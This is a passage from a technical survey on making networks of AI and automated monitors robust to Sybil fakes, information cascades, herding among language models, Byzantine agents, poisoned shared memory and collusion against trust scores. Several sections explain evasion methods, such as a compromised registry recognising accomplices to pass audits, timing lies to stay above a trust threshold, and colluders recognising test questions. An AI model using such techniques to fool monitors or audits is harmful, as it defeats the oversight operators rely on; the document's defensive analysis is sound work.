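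A fake's route can enter the honest region only over an attack edge. All routes that cross the same edge merge and then differ only in how many steps they have left, which gives fewer than *l* possibilities. Each route can register only one key, so one attack edge admits fewer than *l* fakes, however many the attacker creates.

With *n* honest nodes, *l* has to grow in proportion to √*n* log *n*, which makes the limit rather loose in a large network. SybilLimit, the successor, replaces the long route with many short ones. Yu and colleagues compared the two on a synthetic network with a million honest nodes:

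| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the limit per attack edge | √*n* log *n* | log *n* |
| Fakes admitted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest nodes | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Both protocols assume that the honest graph is fast-mixing, meaning that a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point within roughly log *n* steps. Close-knit communities could prevent this, because a walk tends to stay inside them. Yu and colleagues examined data from Friendster, LiveJournal and the publication database DBLP, with up to nearly a million nodes, and found that walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps.

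The limit applies to each attack edge, so the defence is weak wherever attackers can easily obtain such edges. People who accept contact requests from strangers provide them, and so would monitors that connect to new peers automatically. If an attacker takes over an honest node, every link from that node to another honest node becomes an attack edge. The method does little for a group of ten companies, since ten fakes on a single link would already outnumber the honest members.

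Physical meetings can replace relationships of trust. The navigation service Waze collects traffic reports from drivers' phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, wrote software that posed as phones in moving cars. Waze had no strong check on a device's claimed location. A single simulated device could report false congestion or accidents and make Waze reroute drivers, and a large fleet could track the movements of real users. As a defence, they proposed that phones passing near each other sign a record of the meeting. Software on a server cannot meet real cars, so the fakes would again have few links to the honest part of the graph. The researchers tested this defence in simulations.

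### Trust that starts from chosen nodes

EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, limits the influence of fakes without having to identify them. Each node divides one unit of trust among the nodes it has dealt with. A node's score depends on how much trust others give it and on their own scores, and in every round a fixed share *a* of all trust returns to a few seed nodes chosen in advance:

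score(*v*) = (1 − *a*) × Σ score(*u*) × share(*u* → *v*) + *a* × seed(*v*).

The seed values are zero for every node that isn't a seed and add up to 1, so the scores also add up to 1. This is the formula behind PageRank, Google's original ranking of web pages, with links replaced by trust.

Let *S* be the total score of all the attacker's nodes, and let *x* be the trust that honest nodes pass to them each round. The attacker does best if its nodes trust only each other. Then *S* = (1 − *a*)(*S* + *x*), which gives *S* = *x*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With *a* = 0.15 and *x* = 0.02, the attacker's total is about 0.11, whether it has 20 fakes or 20,000. If the returned share went equally to all nodes instead of to the seeds, an attacker with 21 of 30 identities would have a total of at least 0.7, even if no honest node trusted them.

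The seeds are a limited form of the authority that Douceur removed. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues therefore do not regard EigenTrust as fully distributed (*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, 2021). An attacker who captures a seed receives trust in every round, while an honest newcomer has no influence if no trusted node has rated it.

An attacker can also inflate one node's score with a single fake. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes a trick in which the node links only to the fake, and the fake links only back. When *a* = 0.15, trust that reaches the node returns two steps later with 0.85², or about 72%, of its strength, and keeps returning with the same proportional loss. Each arrival therefore counts about 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.6 times, consistent with the three- to fourfold gain the paper reports. To prevent this,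 the paper proposes scoring a node by the chance that a random walk reaches it at least once before restarting, so that repeat visits add nothing. Fakes then help their owner only if walks restart at them, which never happens when every walk starts from a fixed set of trusted nodes.

### Why some node has to be special

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a reputation system needs some such asymmetry. A reputation function takes the graph of who trusts whom and gives every node a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the shape of the graph, not on the nodes' names. As Loiseau presents the theorem in *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric function can stop nodes from improving their rank by creating fakes, even if an attacker is limited to one.

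The attack works by copying the network. Suppose monitor 1 ranks first and monitor 10 last. The owner of monitor 10 registers ten fakes and has them rate each other exactly as the ten real monitors do. The network now consists of two separate, identical graphs. Swapping the names of the two halves leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give the fake monitor 1 the same score as the real one, and the owner of monitor 10 now shares first place. A seed defeats the attack because only the real graph contains it.

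Hopcroft and Sheldon call the theorem's standard very strong, since it requires that fakes never improve anyone's rank, and they aim to limit the damage instead. For a vote, though, the standard can also be too weak. The max-flow measure, for example, scores a node by the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from a seed. Loiseau notes that a fake cannot raise its owner's score under this measure, but Stannat and colleagues point out that the attacker benefits from the sum of the scores. If at most 0.4 can reach monitor 10, that monitor can pass the same 0.4 to each of twenty fakes, because max-flow measures every destination separately. The attacker's 21 nodes then have a combined weight of 8.4, against 8.1 for nine honest monitors with 0.9 each. EigenTrust avoids this because every node has to divide a fixed amount of trust.

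### Identities for AI agents

SAGA, a system for governing AI agents, uses a central authority called the Provider. The Provider checks each user's real-world identity through an outside service, registers the user's agents and enforces rules about which agents may contact which others. A user may own several agents, so "one agent, one vote" would be unsafe even if the Provider worked perfectly. A network that uses such a registry for voting should give each user one vote.

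In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) carried out 16 attacks on the Provider's components to study what happens when an attacker compromises it. In one, the compromised software ignored a failed identity check, or skipped the check, and admitted users not tied to any person. If these users' agents do harm, no one can be held accountable. Replacing the software does not remove these users, so the operator would have to verify every user again or compare the whole register with the identity service's records.

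SAGA's original design suggests running the Provider on several machines, but with a protocol that tolerates only crashes. Laws and colleagues first replaced this with full Byzantine replication, which needs four database copies instead of three to tolerate one fault. Throughput on the most common requests fell to about 1% of the original. A single contact took about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3, which was easier to accept in tasks where language model processing took 8 to 34 seconds. The slowdown therefore matters most for a busy registry. A hybrid system, with one of its ten sections Byzantine-tolerant and reserved for the most sensitive agents, had about twice the original average delay.

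Monitoring the Provider adds much less overhead and kept about 95% of throughput. A trusted verifier compares requests and replies with changes in the database and reports any that do not match within a short window (100 milliseconds in the experiments). It detected every attack the researchers injected, but it depends on a complete record of the traffic and an accurate view of the database.

Users audit the Provider by sending it requests whose correct outcome they know, such as a registration with invalid credentials. With audit requests making up a quarter of the load, the system kept about 85% of its throughput. If the Provider cheats on a fraction *α* of requests and every check on a cheated request exposes it, the chance of detection after *k* independent checks is 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ. At four checks every 15 seconds, the chance of exposing the Provider within a minute is 99.7% if it cheats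 on 30% of requests and 15% if it cheats on 1%.

This calculation assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, and Laws and colleagues advise auditors to imitate ordinary users closely. That may not be enough to detect fake identities, because a compromised Provider doesn't need to recognise the auditors if it can recognise its own accomplices, for example by an agreed e-mail address. It can waive the identity check for them and correctly reject every false registration an auditor tries. The detection experiments included no attacks on identity verification, so they don't show whether auditors would catch this one. Regularly comparing the register with the identity service's own records would address this attack more directly.

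### Separate identities, same model

Ten companies that rent the same language model can pass every identity check, since each has a verified owner, its own key and its own machine. But because they share a model, one planted sentence may win all ten votes, as many as an attacker would get by registering ten fakes. The attacker needs no fake identities or attack edges, so a certificate check would find nothing false, and revoking the certificates would remove ten honest members.

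Trust weighting will give every copy a high weight if all ten are accurate on ordinary payments. If the network gave less weight to nodes that behave alike, as FoolsGold does with updates in shared model training, it would also give less weight to sound monitors, because they agree on most easy cases.

A network therefore needs to record who owns each node and which model and sources it uses. Ownership records let the network limit each owner's votes. Model and source records supply the list of monitors that can fail together, which the kernel rule needs, but they are harder to verify. A vendor may rent its model from another company without telling its customers, and a key built into a machine identifies the hardware but not necessarily the model that produced the verdict.

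## How one false report spreads through a network

Ten monitors with separate owners, models and sources can still all repeat one monitor's mistake if they read each other's reports before making their own. A voting rule then counts ten verdicts, although most may be copies of the first one or two.

### The information cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that even participants who reason perfectly and have no wish to conform can copy one another. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for a participant to follow those before it, whatever its own evidence suggests.

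Suppose ten monitors judge a new supplier's account one after another. The account is harmless, but each monitor starts by assigning a 50% probability to fraud. Each has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees the earlier reports but not the evidence behind them. It then reports whichever answer is more probable, or flips a coin if the two are equally probable.

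1. Monitor 1 has only its own evidence, so it reports what that suggests.
2. Monitor 2 can infer monitor 1's evidence from the report. If its own evidence agrees, it repeats the report. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it flips a coin.
3. If the first two reports conflict, they cancel out, and monitor 3 is in the same position as monitor 1. If they match, they outweigh whatever evidence monitor 3 has, so it repeats them.
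4. After two matching reports, monitor 4 knows that monitor 3 would have repeated them in any case. The third report therefore tells it nothing new, so it repeats them too, as does every later monitor.

An attacker secretly controls monitor 1 and makes it report fraud every time. The other monitors treat these reports as 70% reliable.

| After two reports | Monitor 1 honest | Monitor 1 corrupted |
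|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195 | 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65 |
| One of each | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Network settles on the wrong answer | 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.25 | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.74 |

The last row accounts for the process starting again after two conflicting reports. With an honest first reporter, the network settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than one monitor working alone. The figure rises to about 74% when the first reporter is corrupted. It falls to 47% if the corrupted monitor reports second and 35% if it reports third, because by then the others have often settled on an answer.

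A cascade starts on thin evidence. A monitor whose own evidence contradicts two matching reports still considers the reports right, but with a probability of only 57%, because the second could have come from a coin flip. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the condition under which reports stop carrying information. If *b* is the probability of fraud judging by the public reports alone, and *q* is the accuracy of a monitor's own evidence, a report reveals that evidence only while

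1 − *q* ≤ *b* ≤ *q*.

Here *q* is 0.7, and two reports of fraud raise *b* to about 0.75. A thousand more reports would not change *b*.

Trust in the first monitor can make the problem worse. Suppose monitor 1 is known to be right 71% of the time. Monitor 2's evidence can no longer cancel out the first report, so all the others copy monitor 1. The network is then wrong 29% of the time, or always if monitor 1 is corrupted. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that later participants would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest, since the second would then use its own evidence. They suggest that the least accurate should ideally decide first, but note that this order is unlikely to arise by itself. They also advise anyone who wants to spread a useful innovation to persuade the first and best-informed person. The same method would work equally well for spreading a false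 alert.

### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

If monitors share their evidence as well as their verdicts, a monitor that goes along with the majority despite contrary evidence still adds that evidence to the pool. Enough contrary evidence will reverse the majority. With ten monitors and the same 70% accuracy, a decision based on all ten pieces of evidence is wrong about 10% of the time. If one monitor contributes false evidence, the error rate is about 18%, wherever that monitor comes in the order.

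Keeping all ten verdicts sealed until the last one is in gives the same figures, because a monitor that cannot see the others' reports can only report its own evidence. The disadvantage is that no monitor can use another's discovery until then. A network could shorten this delay by sealing only the first few verdicts on each account.

Another remedy is an occasional independent check that everyone can see. Since a cascade rests on one or two reports, one new piece of public evidence can break it, however many participants have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release, no more reliable than one person's evidence, raises this to 86%, and ten releases raise it to 98%. In a payment network,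 a phone call to the supplier's bank could serve as this check, provided its result reaches every node.

Raw evidence also helps monitors recognise when several reports come from one source. If monitors 1 and 2 both attach the same forged e-mail, monitor 3 can count it once. But the e-mail may contain planted instructions, which would reach every monitor that reads it. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends that a language model interpreting such material should work in isolation, return only a bounded claim, and have no authority over credentials, stored evidence or enforcement. A network could therefore share a few fixed fields, such as the source, the time and the result of each check, and keep the original document in isolated storage for anyone who needs to verify it.

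### Herding among language models

The participants in this theory weigh evidence perfectly, but language models do not. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly language models follow each other, using 168,480 agents across 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others did not. The researchers ran eight parallel populations of 720 agents for each model and type of display.

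Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did when the list ranked songs by their count. The same was true for 12 of the 13 when the counts were visible but the songs were in random order. On average, the models moved away from their independent judgement about nine times as far as people had in an earlier experiment with unranked songs, and about four times as far with ranked ones. This comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them.

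Stronger models herded less. Models without built-in reasoning moved two to three times as far from their independent judgement as reasoning models did, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when it saw a ranked list. Today's best monitors may therefore be less prone to herding than the averages suggest. The task had no right answer and no attacker, so the results cannot show how often herding would make a monitor wrong. They do suggest that an alert network should not show a model the number of earlier accusers until the model has given its own verdict, and should not sort cases by that number.

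### When a few contacts are enough

In a peer-to-peer network, each node receives reports only from its contacts, so how an error spreads depends on which nodes are connected. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node switches from "allow" to "block" once a certain fraction of its contacts have switched, and never switches back.

Suppose a monitor blocks an account when at least 20% of its contacts report it. A monitor with five or fewer contacts then needs only one report, which makes it what Watts calls vulnerable, while a monitor with six contacts needs two. A single false report can therefore spread at first only through vulnerable monitors. If enough of these are connected to each other, the error spreads through the network until well-connected monitors have enough blocking contacts to block the account too.

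Watts derived a condition for this on random networks. Let *p*ₖ be the share of nodes with *k* contacts, *v*ₖ the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and *z* the average number of contacts. A single node can set off a cascade through a large part of the network if

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) × *v*ₖ × *p*ₖ > *z*.

For a threshold of 18%, this happens when the average number of contacts is between about one and six. With fewer contacts, the network splits into small groups, and an error cannot spread beyond its group. With more contacts, most nodes need two or more reports before they block anything.

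Networks just below the upper limit are the hardest to judge from experience. When Watts simulated one with 1,000 nodes and an average of 6.14 contacts per node, 999 of 1,000 starting errors stayed small, but the other spread to almost every node. An operator of such a network could watch hundreds of false reports die out and reasonably conclude that the network was safe.

Networks in which a few nodes have very many contacts resist random errors better than more even networks with the same average number of contacts. But an attacker who starts from a well-connected node has a better chance of causing a cascade, especially if the network is sparse. Cascades are also more likely when thresholds vary between nodes, because some nodes with many contacts will then still react to one report.

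Requiring every node to hear from two contacts before accepting a report would stop a single report from spreading, whether true or false. An attacker with two connected nodes might still spread a false one. A hub that distributes every entry automatically offers even less protection, since one bad entry or faulty security update reaches all subscribers without any of them deciding whether to accept it.

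Language models do not quite follow Watts's rule, because they respond to the number of contacts who have shared something as well as the fraction. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested agents running the small model Mistral 7B by telling them how many of their contacts had shared a political post and asking whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30% of them had shared it. For an agent with 152 contacts, the threshold was about 10%.

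Well-connected language-model agents may therefore start sharing a message more readily than a fixed threshold suggests. The wording of a message also affects whether agents share it. When one of their three contacts shared a post about gun rights, agents passed it on 82% of the time, but they passed on each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In a network of 1,000 agents with two contacts on average, the gun-rights post spread from about 1.6% of the agents to 73%, while the reach of the other posts increased only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

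Baumann and Starnini studied post sharing and prompted their agents to maximise engagement, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily a payment monitor would copy an alert. Their method transfers more easily. They queried a single agent 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, then used the results to predict cascades in the full network, including their tipping point. An operator could test a monitor the same way, using invented alerts, before connecting it to others.

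### Discarding extreme neighbours

Nodes that score an account from 0 (malicious) to 1 (harmless) can also average their scores repeatedly until they agree. This is unsafe without a filter, because a single node that never changes its score can gradually pull all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple defence. If up to *F* nodes may be faulty, each node does the following in every round:

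1. It collects its neighbours' scores.
2. Among the scores higher than its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It does the same with the lowest scores below its own.
4. It averages the remaining scores with its own.

If no honest node has more than *F* faulty neighbours, every honest node's score stays within the range of the honest nodes' starting scores. For example, if those scores started between 0.6 and 0.9, an attacker cannot push any of them below 0.6. This holds for any network layout, but it does not guarantee that the honest nodes will agree.

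LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is connected to every other node in its group and to exactly two in the other. Suppose the first group scores a supplier at 0.9, the second scores it at 0.1, and *F* is 2. Each node discards the two scores from the other group as extreme and averages only its own group's scores, so the scores never change. The groups remain divided even though no node is faulty and disconnecting the network would require removing five nodes.

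The example fails because no node has enough neighbours outside its own group. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. When there are no faulty nodes, (*F* + 1)-robustness is enough, because at least one outside score then passes the filter. Faulty nodes make the requirement stricter, because they may be the ones that connect the groups. For up to *F* faulty nodes that send everyone the same false score, LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the filter guarantees agreement exactly when the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups, either every node in one of them has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group, or at least *F* + 1 nodes across the two groups do.

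This result applies to AI monitors that exchange numerical scores, whatever produces the scores. But the filter has a serious drawback in an alert network, because it can discard true alerts as well as false ones. Suppose nine monitors know nothing about an account and score it 0.5, while the tenth has correctly identified it as fraudulent and scores it 0. If all ten are connected and *F* is 1, the other nine discard the tenth's score in every round. The tenth averages its own score with eight scores of 0.5, so it moves to 0.44, then to 0.49, and continues toward 0.5.

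### Faulty agents in groups of language models

A filter could avoid this problem by discarding bad answers instead of unusual ones. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested such a method on questions with known answers. Each agent answers the question, receives its neighbours' answers and scores them for correctness. It discards up to *F* of the answers it scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

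The main tests used seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one adversary that sent a weak model's answers and claimed to be completely confident in them. Lee and colleagues set *F* to 3, so that it also covered the weak agents. For comparison, they ran an earlier method in which agents rely on the confidence their neighbours report. On 100 maths problems, the strong agents' accuracy changed as follows:

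| Layout | Using reported confidence | Scoring neighbours' answers |
|---|---|---|
| MERG, a robust graph design | 79% → 48% | 77% → 80% |
| Fully connected | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Random graph | 80% → 41% | 81% → 77% |

One false claim of confidence did great damage under the earlier method. The new method prevented this damage, though on these problems it mostly preserved the strong agents' existing accuracy. The weak agents gained 4 to 13 percentage points. In a later test on competition maths, with four GPT-5.6 agents and three adversaries, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the earlier method and to 93% under the new one. Results were similar in a network of nine agents, where a majority vote of the honest agents was right on 87% to 90% of problems.

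All of these tasks were question answering. An agent can rework a maths problem to check a neighbour's answer, but a monitor often can't tell from an alert alone whether an account belongs to a fraudster. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on agents' ability to recognise correct answers, and that an overconfident agent could discard them. Every layout they tested also met their robustness condition, so the experiments don't show how much the condition matters. With seven agents and six rounds, the method also requires 91 model calls, compared with seven for seven independent answers.

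Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared different ways of organising the work. They took six existing systems of two to five agents and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On average, performance fell by:

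- 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a judge or critic sees the work of several others;
- 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talk to each other;
- 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next.

In a chain, later agents see only what the faulty agent passes on, whereas the judge in a hierarchy can usually compare several versions. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. But the comparison covered only two systems of each type, and the systems also differed in their roles and number of agents, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

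The tasks were programming, maths, translation and judging which of two chatbot replies was better. Performance fell by 5.4% on judging, the task closest to monitoring, and by 22.6% on programming. Huang and colleagues also tried telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct those messages. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems. The inspector was itself a kind of monitor, but it was never the faulty agent in the experiments.

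### Messages that spread themselves and poisoned shared memory

Some harmful messages cause the agents that receive them to pass them on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of such messages with up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. Each agent carrying the message can reach at most one new agent per round, so the number of carriers can at most double each round, and going from one carrier to a million takes at least 20 rounds. If half of the contacts succeed, early growth is 50% per round, and reaching a million carriers takes at least 34 rounds. If each carrier also has a 30% chance of deleting the message each round, growth slows to 20%, and at a 50% chance the number of carriers stops growing. Imperfect filtering and deletion can therefore contain a message, as long as agents remove it at least as fast as they pass it on.

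Shared memory lets an error spread without any message between agents, because one agent can retrieve a note that another has saved. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat analysis of an AI system for network monitoring, gives two examples. An attacker who alters the alert history can make the system miss a repeated attack, and a poisoned entry in shared memory can lead another agent to misclassify events.

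Most experiments on poisoned memory involve tasks other than monitoring. Chu found, in the literature up to April 2026, no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, but researchers have since begun to develop them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 cases, each spread over several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effects on later behaviour varied widely. A result from one memory system is therefore a poor guide to another, even if both use the same language model.

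Checking each note when an agent saves it is not enough. *MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes notes that are harmful in themselves, which such a check can often catch, from two less obvious cases. In the first, several notes look plausible separately but mislead an agent that retrieves them together. For example, one note might state that the bank verifies all changes submitted on form 12, and another that monitors need not recheck anything the bank has verified. In the second, a note stays inactive until an ordinary event triggers it.

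*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested checks when an agent writes a note, when an agent retrieves one, when the system moves a note from private to shared memory, and when a different agent reuses it. The guard gives each note a risk score based on its origin, history and wording, and a note derived from a suspicious one inherits part of its risk. The researchers compared all four checks with a check at retrieval only, using the same scoring, as agents chose actions in AppWorld, a benchmark built around everyday apps. Averaged over four communication layouts, using all four checks raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4% and cut the rate at which retrieved notes did damage from 21.6% to 0.1%.

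These figures probably overstate what the guard would achieve in practice. Its scoring relies partly on lists of suspicious phrases, and the attackers, who did not know about the guard, made no effort to avoid those phrases. The guard also used the benchmark's reference answers to determine whether each task had succeeded, and reduced its trust in notes that had contributed to failures. A payment monitor may not get evidence that it has cleared a fraud for weeks, and may never get evidence that it has blocked an honest payment. None of the guard's other tests, which included question answering, involved monitoring.

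Deleting a poisoned note from the shared store may not undo its effects. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring a database does not remove conclusions already in a model's context, the text it is currently working from. An agent that has read the note about form 12 may have written in its own summary that a certain supplier is verified, and may keep relying on that summary after the note is deleted. The paper proposes recording which premises each conclusion depends on, so that a rollback can also remove every conclusion drawn from the poisoned note.

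## Experiments with trust scores in collaborative intrusion detection

To limit the damage from false reports, nodes in collaborative intrusion detection networks estimate from experience how reliable each peer is. In the design by Fung and colleagues, a node weights its peers' replies by trust, which it bases largely on their answers to disguised test questions. A test might be a recorded intrusion that an administrator has confirmed.

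### How a trust score rises and falls

The simplest version counts each reply as right or wrong. After *r* right and *w* wrong replies, a peer's score is

trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2).

The added numbers stand for one imaginary right reply and one imaginary wrong one, so a newcomer starts at 0.5 and a few early replies cannot push its score to an extreme. This is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior assumption and revises it with each observation.

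Fung and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the method to more than two outcomes. A node's peers reply with a ranking between 0 and 1, so a reply can be partly right. The node gives each reply a satisfaction score, which is lower the further the reply is from the correct ranking. It rounds the score to one of ten levels and keeps a count for each level. Trust is the average of the levels, weighted by their counts.

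To react faster when a peer changes its behaviour, the node shrinks its old counts before it adds a new reply:

new counts = λᵗ × old counts + latest reply.

Here *t* is the time since the previous reply, and the forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose monitor 10 answers 98 tests correctly, then an attacker takes it over and it answers the next ten falsely. The table uses the right-or-wrong version with one unit of time between replies and λ set to 0.9, the value Fung and colleagues used in their simulations. A peer counts as trusted if its score is at least 0.8.

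| | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after 98 right replies | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| Trust after ten false replies | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| False replies needed to fall below 0.8 | 24 | 3 |
| Right replies needed to return to 0.8 after the ten false ones | none | 12 |

With forgetting, an endless record weighs no more than ten full-weight replies, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. Ten false replies reduce the old record to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its weight. The two imaginary replies also fade in this formula. If those two kept their full weight, the ten false replies would lower trust from 0.92 to 0.37.

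A short memory lowers a traitor's trust quickly but, as the last row of the table shows, also restores it quickly. An attacker that knows the formula can avoid punishment altogether. Each false reply multiplies trust by 0.9, so the attacker can lie whenever its trust is at least 0.89 and still stay above 0.8, which in the long run allows one false reply in every seven. A node that lies once in a hundred replies is safer still, because the first lie has practically no weight left by the time of the second.

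Fung and colleagues' system is stricter than this simple version. It compares the threshold with the lower end of a 95% range around the trust score, so the amount of evidence also matters. In the right-or-wrong version, a trust score of 0.9 based on ten replies has a lower end of about 0.72 and fails, while the same score based on 200 replies has a lower end of about 0.86 and passes. The rule makes it harder for occasional liars to pass, but also for honest nodes that make as many mistakes or receive few tests.

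Peers that score well above or below the threshold therefore receive two tests a day, while those near it receive 10 or 20. If a trusted peer starts to lie, the range around its score widens and the tests become more frequent. Because old evidence loses weight over time rather than with each reply, a burst of tests soon outweighs it.

### What the simulations found

Fung and colleagues tested the system on simulated detectors with low, medium or high expertise. In one experiment, honest newcomers needed four to five days to reach the threshold, compared with one day under an earlier model by Duma and colleagues, which makes no prior assumption about newcomers. The slower start makes rejoining under a new identity less attractive.

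In the betrayal attack, one of a node's seven peers was malicious. This peer was an expert that behaved honestly for 50 days and then always gave the most harmful false reply. The quality of the combined replies dropped sharply on the first day of betrayal under all three trust models compared. It recovered fastest under the Dirichlet model and slowest under the model without forgetting. Trust scores thus shortened the period of damage but did not prevent it. That may be enough against a worm that spreads for weeks, but not against a theft that can be completed on the first day with one forged invoice.

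Another experiment tested peers that alternated between lying and honesty. It used 15 peers, divided equally among the three levels of expertise. The malicious peers were experts that repeatedly lied together for two days and then behaved honestly for six. Fung and colleagues varied the malicious share from 0% to 80%. Their system still detected intrusions well when most peers were dishonest, but the two older models did not.

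A vote needs an honest majority when a node has only the votes to go on. This node also knows the correct answers to its tests, so it can discount a lying majority as long as the peers that lie about real events also lie on tests. The simulated attackers lied about both on the same days. They were also dishonest a quarter of the time, much more often than a careful attacker would need to be.

### Asking until the evidence suffices

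A weighted average uses every reply and treats a false alarm and a missed threat as equally harmful. In *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Zhu, Fung and colleagues (2010) proposed asking peers one at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The node separately tracks how often each peer detects real intrusions and how often it raises false alarms, giving less weight to older observations.

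After each reply, the node updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the replies so far if there is an intrusion, divided by their probability if there is none. It raises an alarm once the ratio reaches an upper limit, clears the event once the ratio reaches a lower limit, and otherwise asks another peer. The limits follow from the error rates that the operator will accept:

upper limit = detection rate / false-alarm rate,

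lower limit = (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

In the paper's example, the operator wants to detect at least 95% of intrusions with at most 10% false alarms, which sets the limits on the ratio at 9.5 and about 0.056. Suppose every peer detects 80% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless events. Each "intrusion" reply then multiplies the ratio by 4, and each "harmless" reply divides it by 4. If the first two replies are "intrusion", the ratio reaches 16, which is above the upper limit, and the questioning ends with an alarm. Clearing the event takes three "harmless" replies because the operator accepts fewer misses than false alarms.

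Zhu and colleagues compared this sequential method with a simple average and a weighted average in a simulated network of ten nodes. The sequential method had the lowest penalty for wrong decisions at every setting they tried, and its advantage grew as they raised the penalty for a missed intrusion. A node had to consult about 50 peers with an expertise of 0.2 to reach the target error rates, but only three with an expertise of 0.7.

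Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the peers err independently. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable for well-chosen peers and leave collusion and correlated replies to later work. For AI monitors, this assumption is the method's weak point. If the first two peers run the same model on the same document, the second "intrusion" reply adds no information. Suppose the node starts from even odds and the first reply raises the probability of an intrusion to 80%. The probability should stay there after the second reply, but the node calculates 94% and stops consulting peers.

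Stopping early also helps colluders. If a node has ten peers and asks them in random order, two colluders will be the first two in only one of 45 cases on average. But if it asks its most trusted peers first, two colluders with excellent records can decide the outcome before any honest peer replies.

### Attackers that recognise the tests

Fung and colleagues argue that collusion does not harm their network, because each node rates its peers using its own tests rather than other nodes' reports. This defends against colluding nodes that give each other good reports, but fails against those that can tell a test from a real request.

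Li, Meng and colleagues (2016) built such an attack in *PMFA*. The colluding nodes pool the messages they receive to work out which are real requests. This can work, for instance, if a node sends a real request to several peers at once but tests each peer separately. The colluders then lie in reply to real requests and answer everything else truthfully. They stayed trusted in both a simulated and a real network. No forgetting factor helps, because the record contains no false replies to weigh.

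One fix is to send tests in exactly the same way as real requests. Li, Meng and colleagues tried this in *Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, and the attackers' trust scores fell quickly. But Li and Kwok, in *Challenge-based collaborative intrusion detection networks under passive message fingerprint attack*, found that attackers could still recognize tests after a network had improved how it sent them.

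An attacker may not need to recognise tests if they are rare. Meng, Luo and colleagues point out in *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2016) that the chance of a lie falling on a test equals the share of tests among all messages. If ten of a day's 100 messages are tests, a single lie has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Even a lie told in response to a test lowers the node's trust only slightly.

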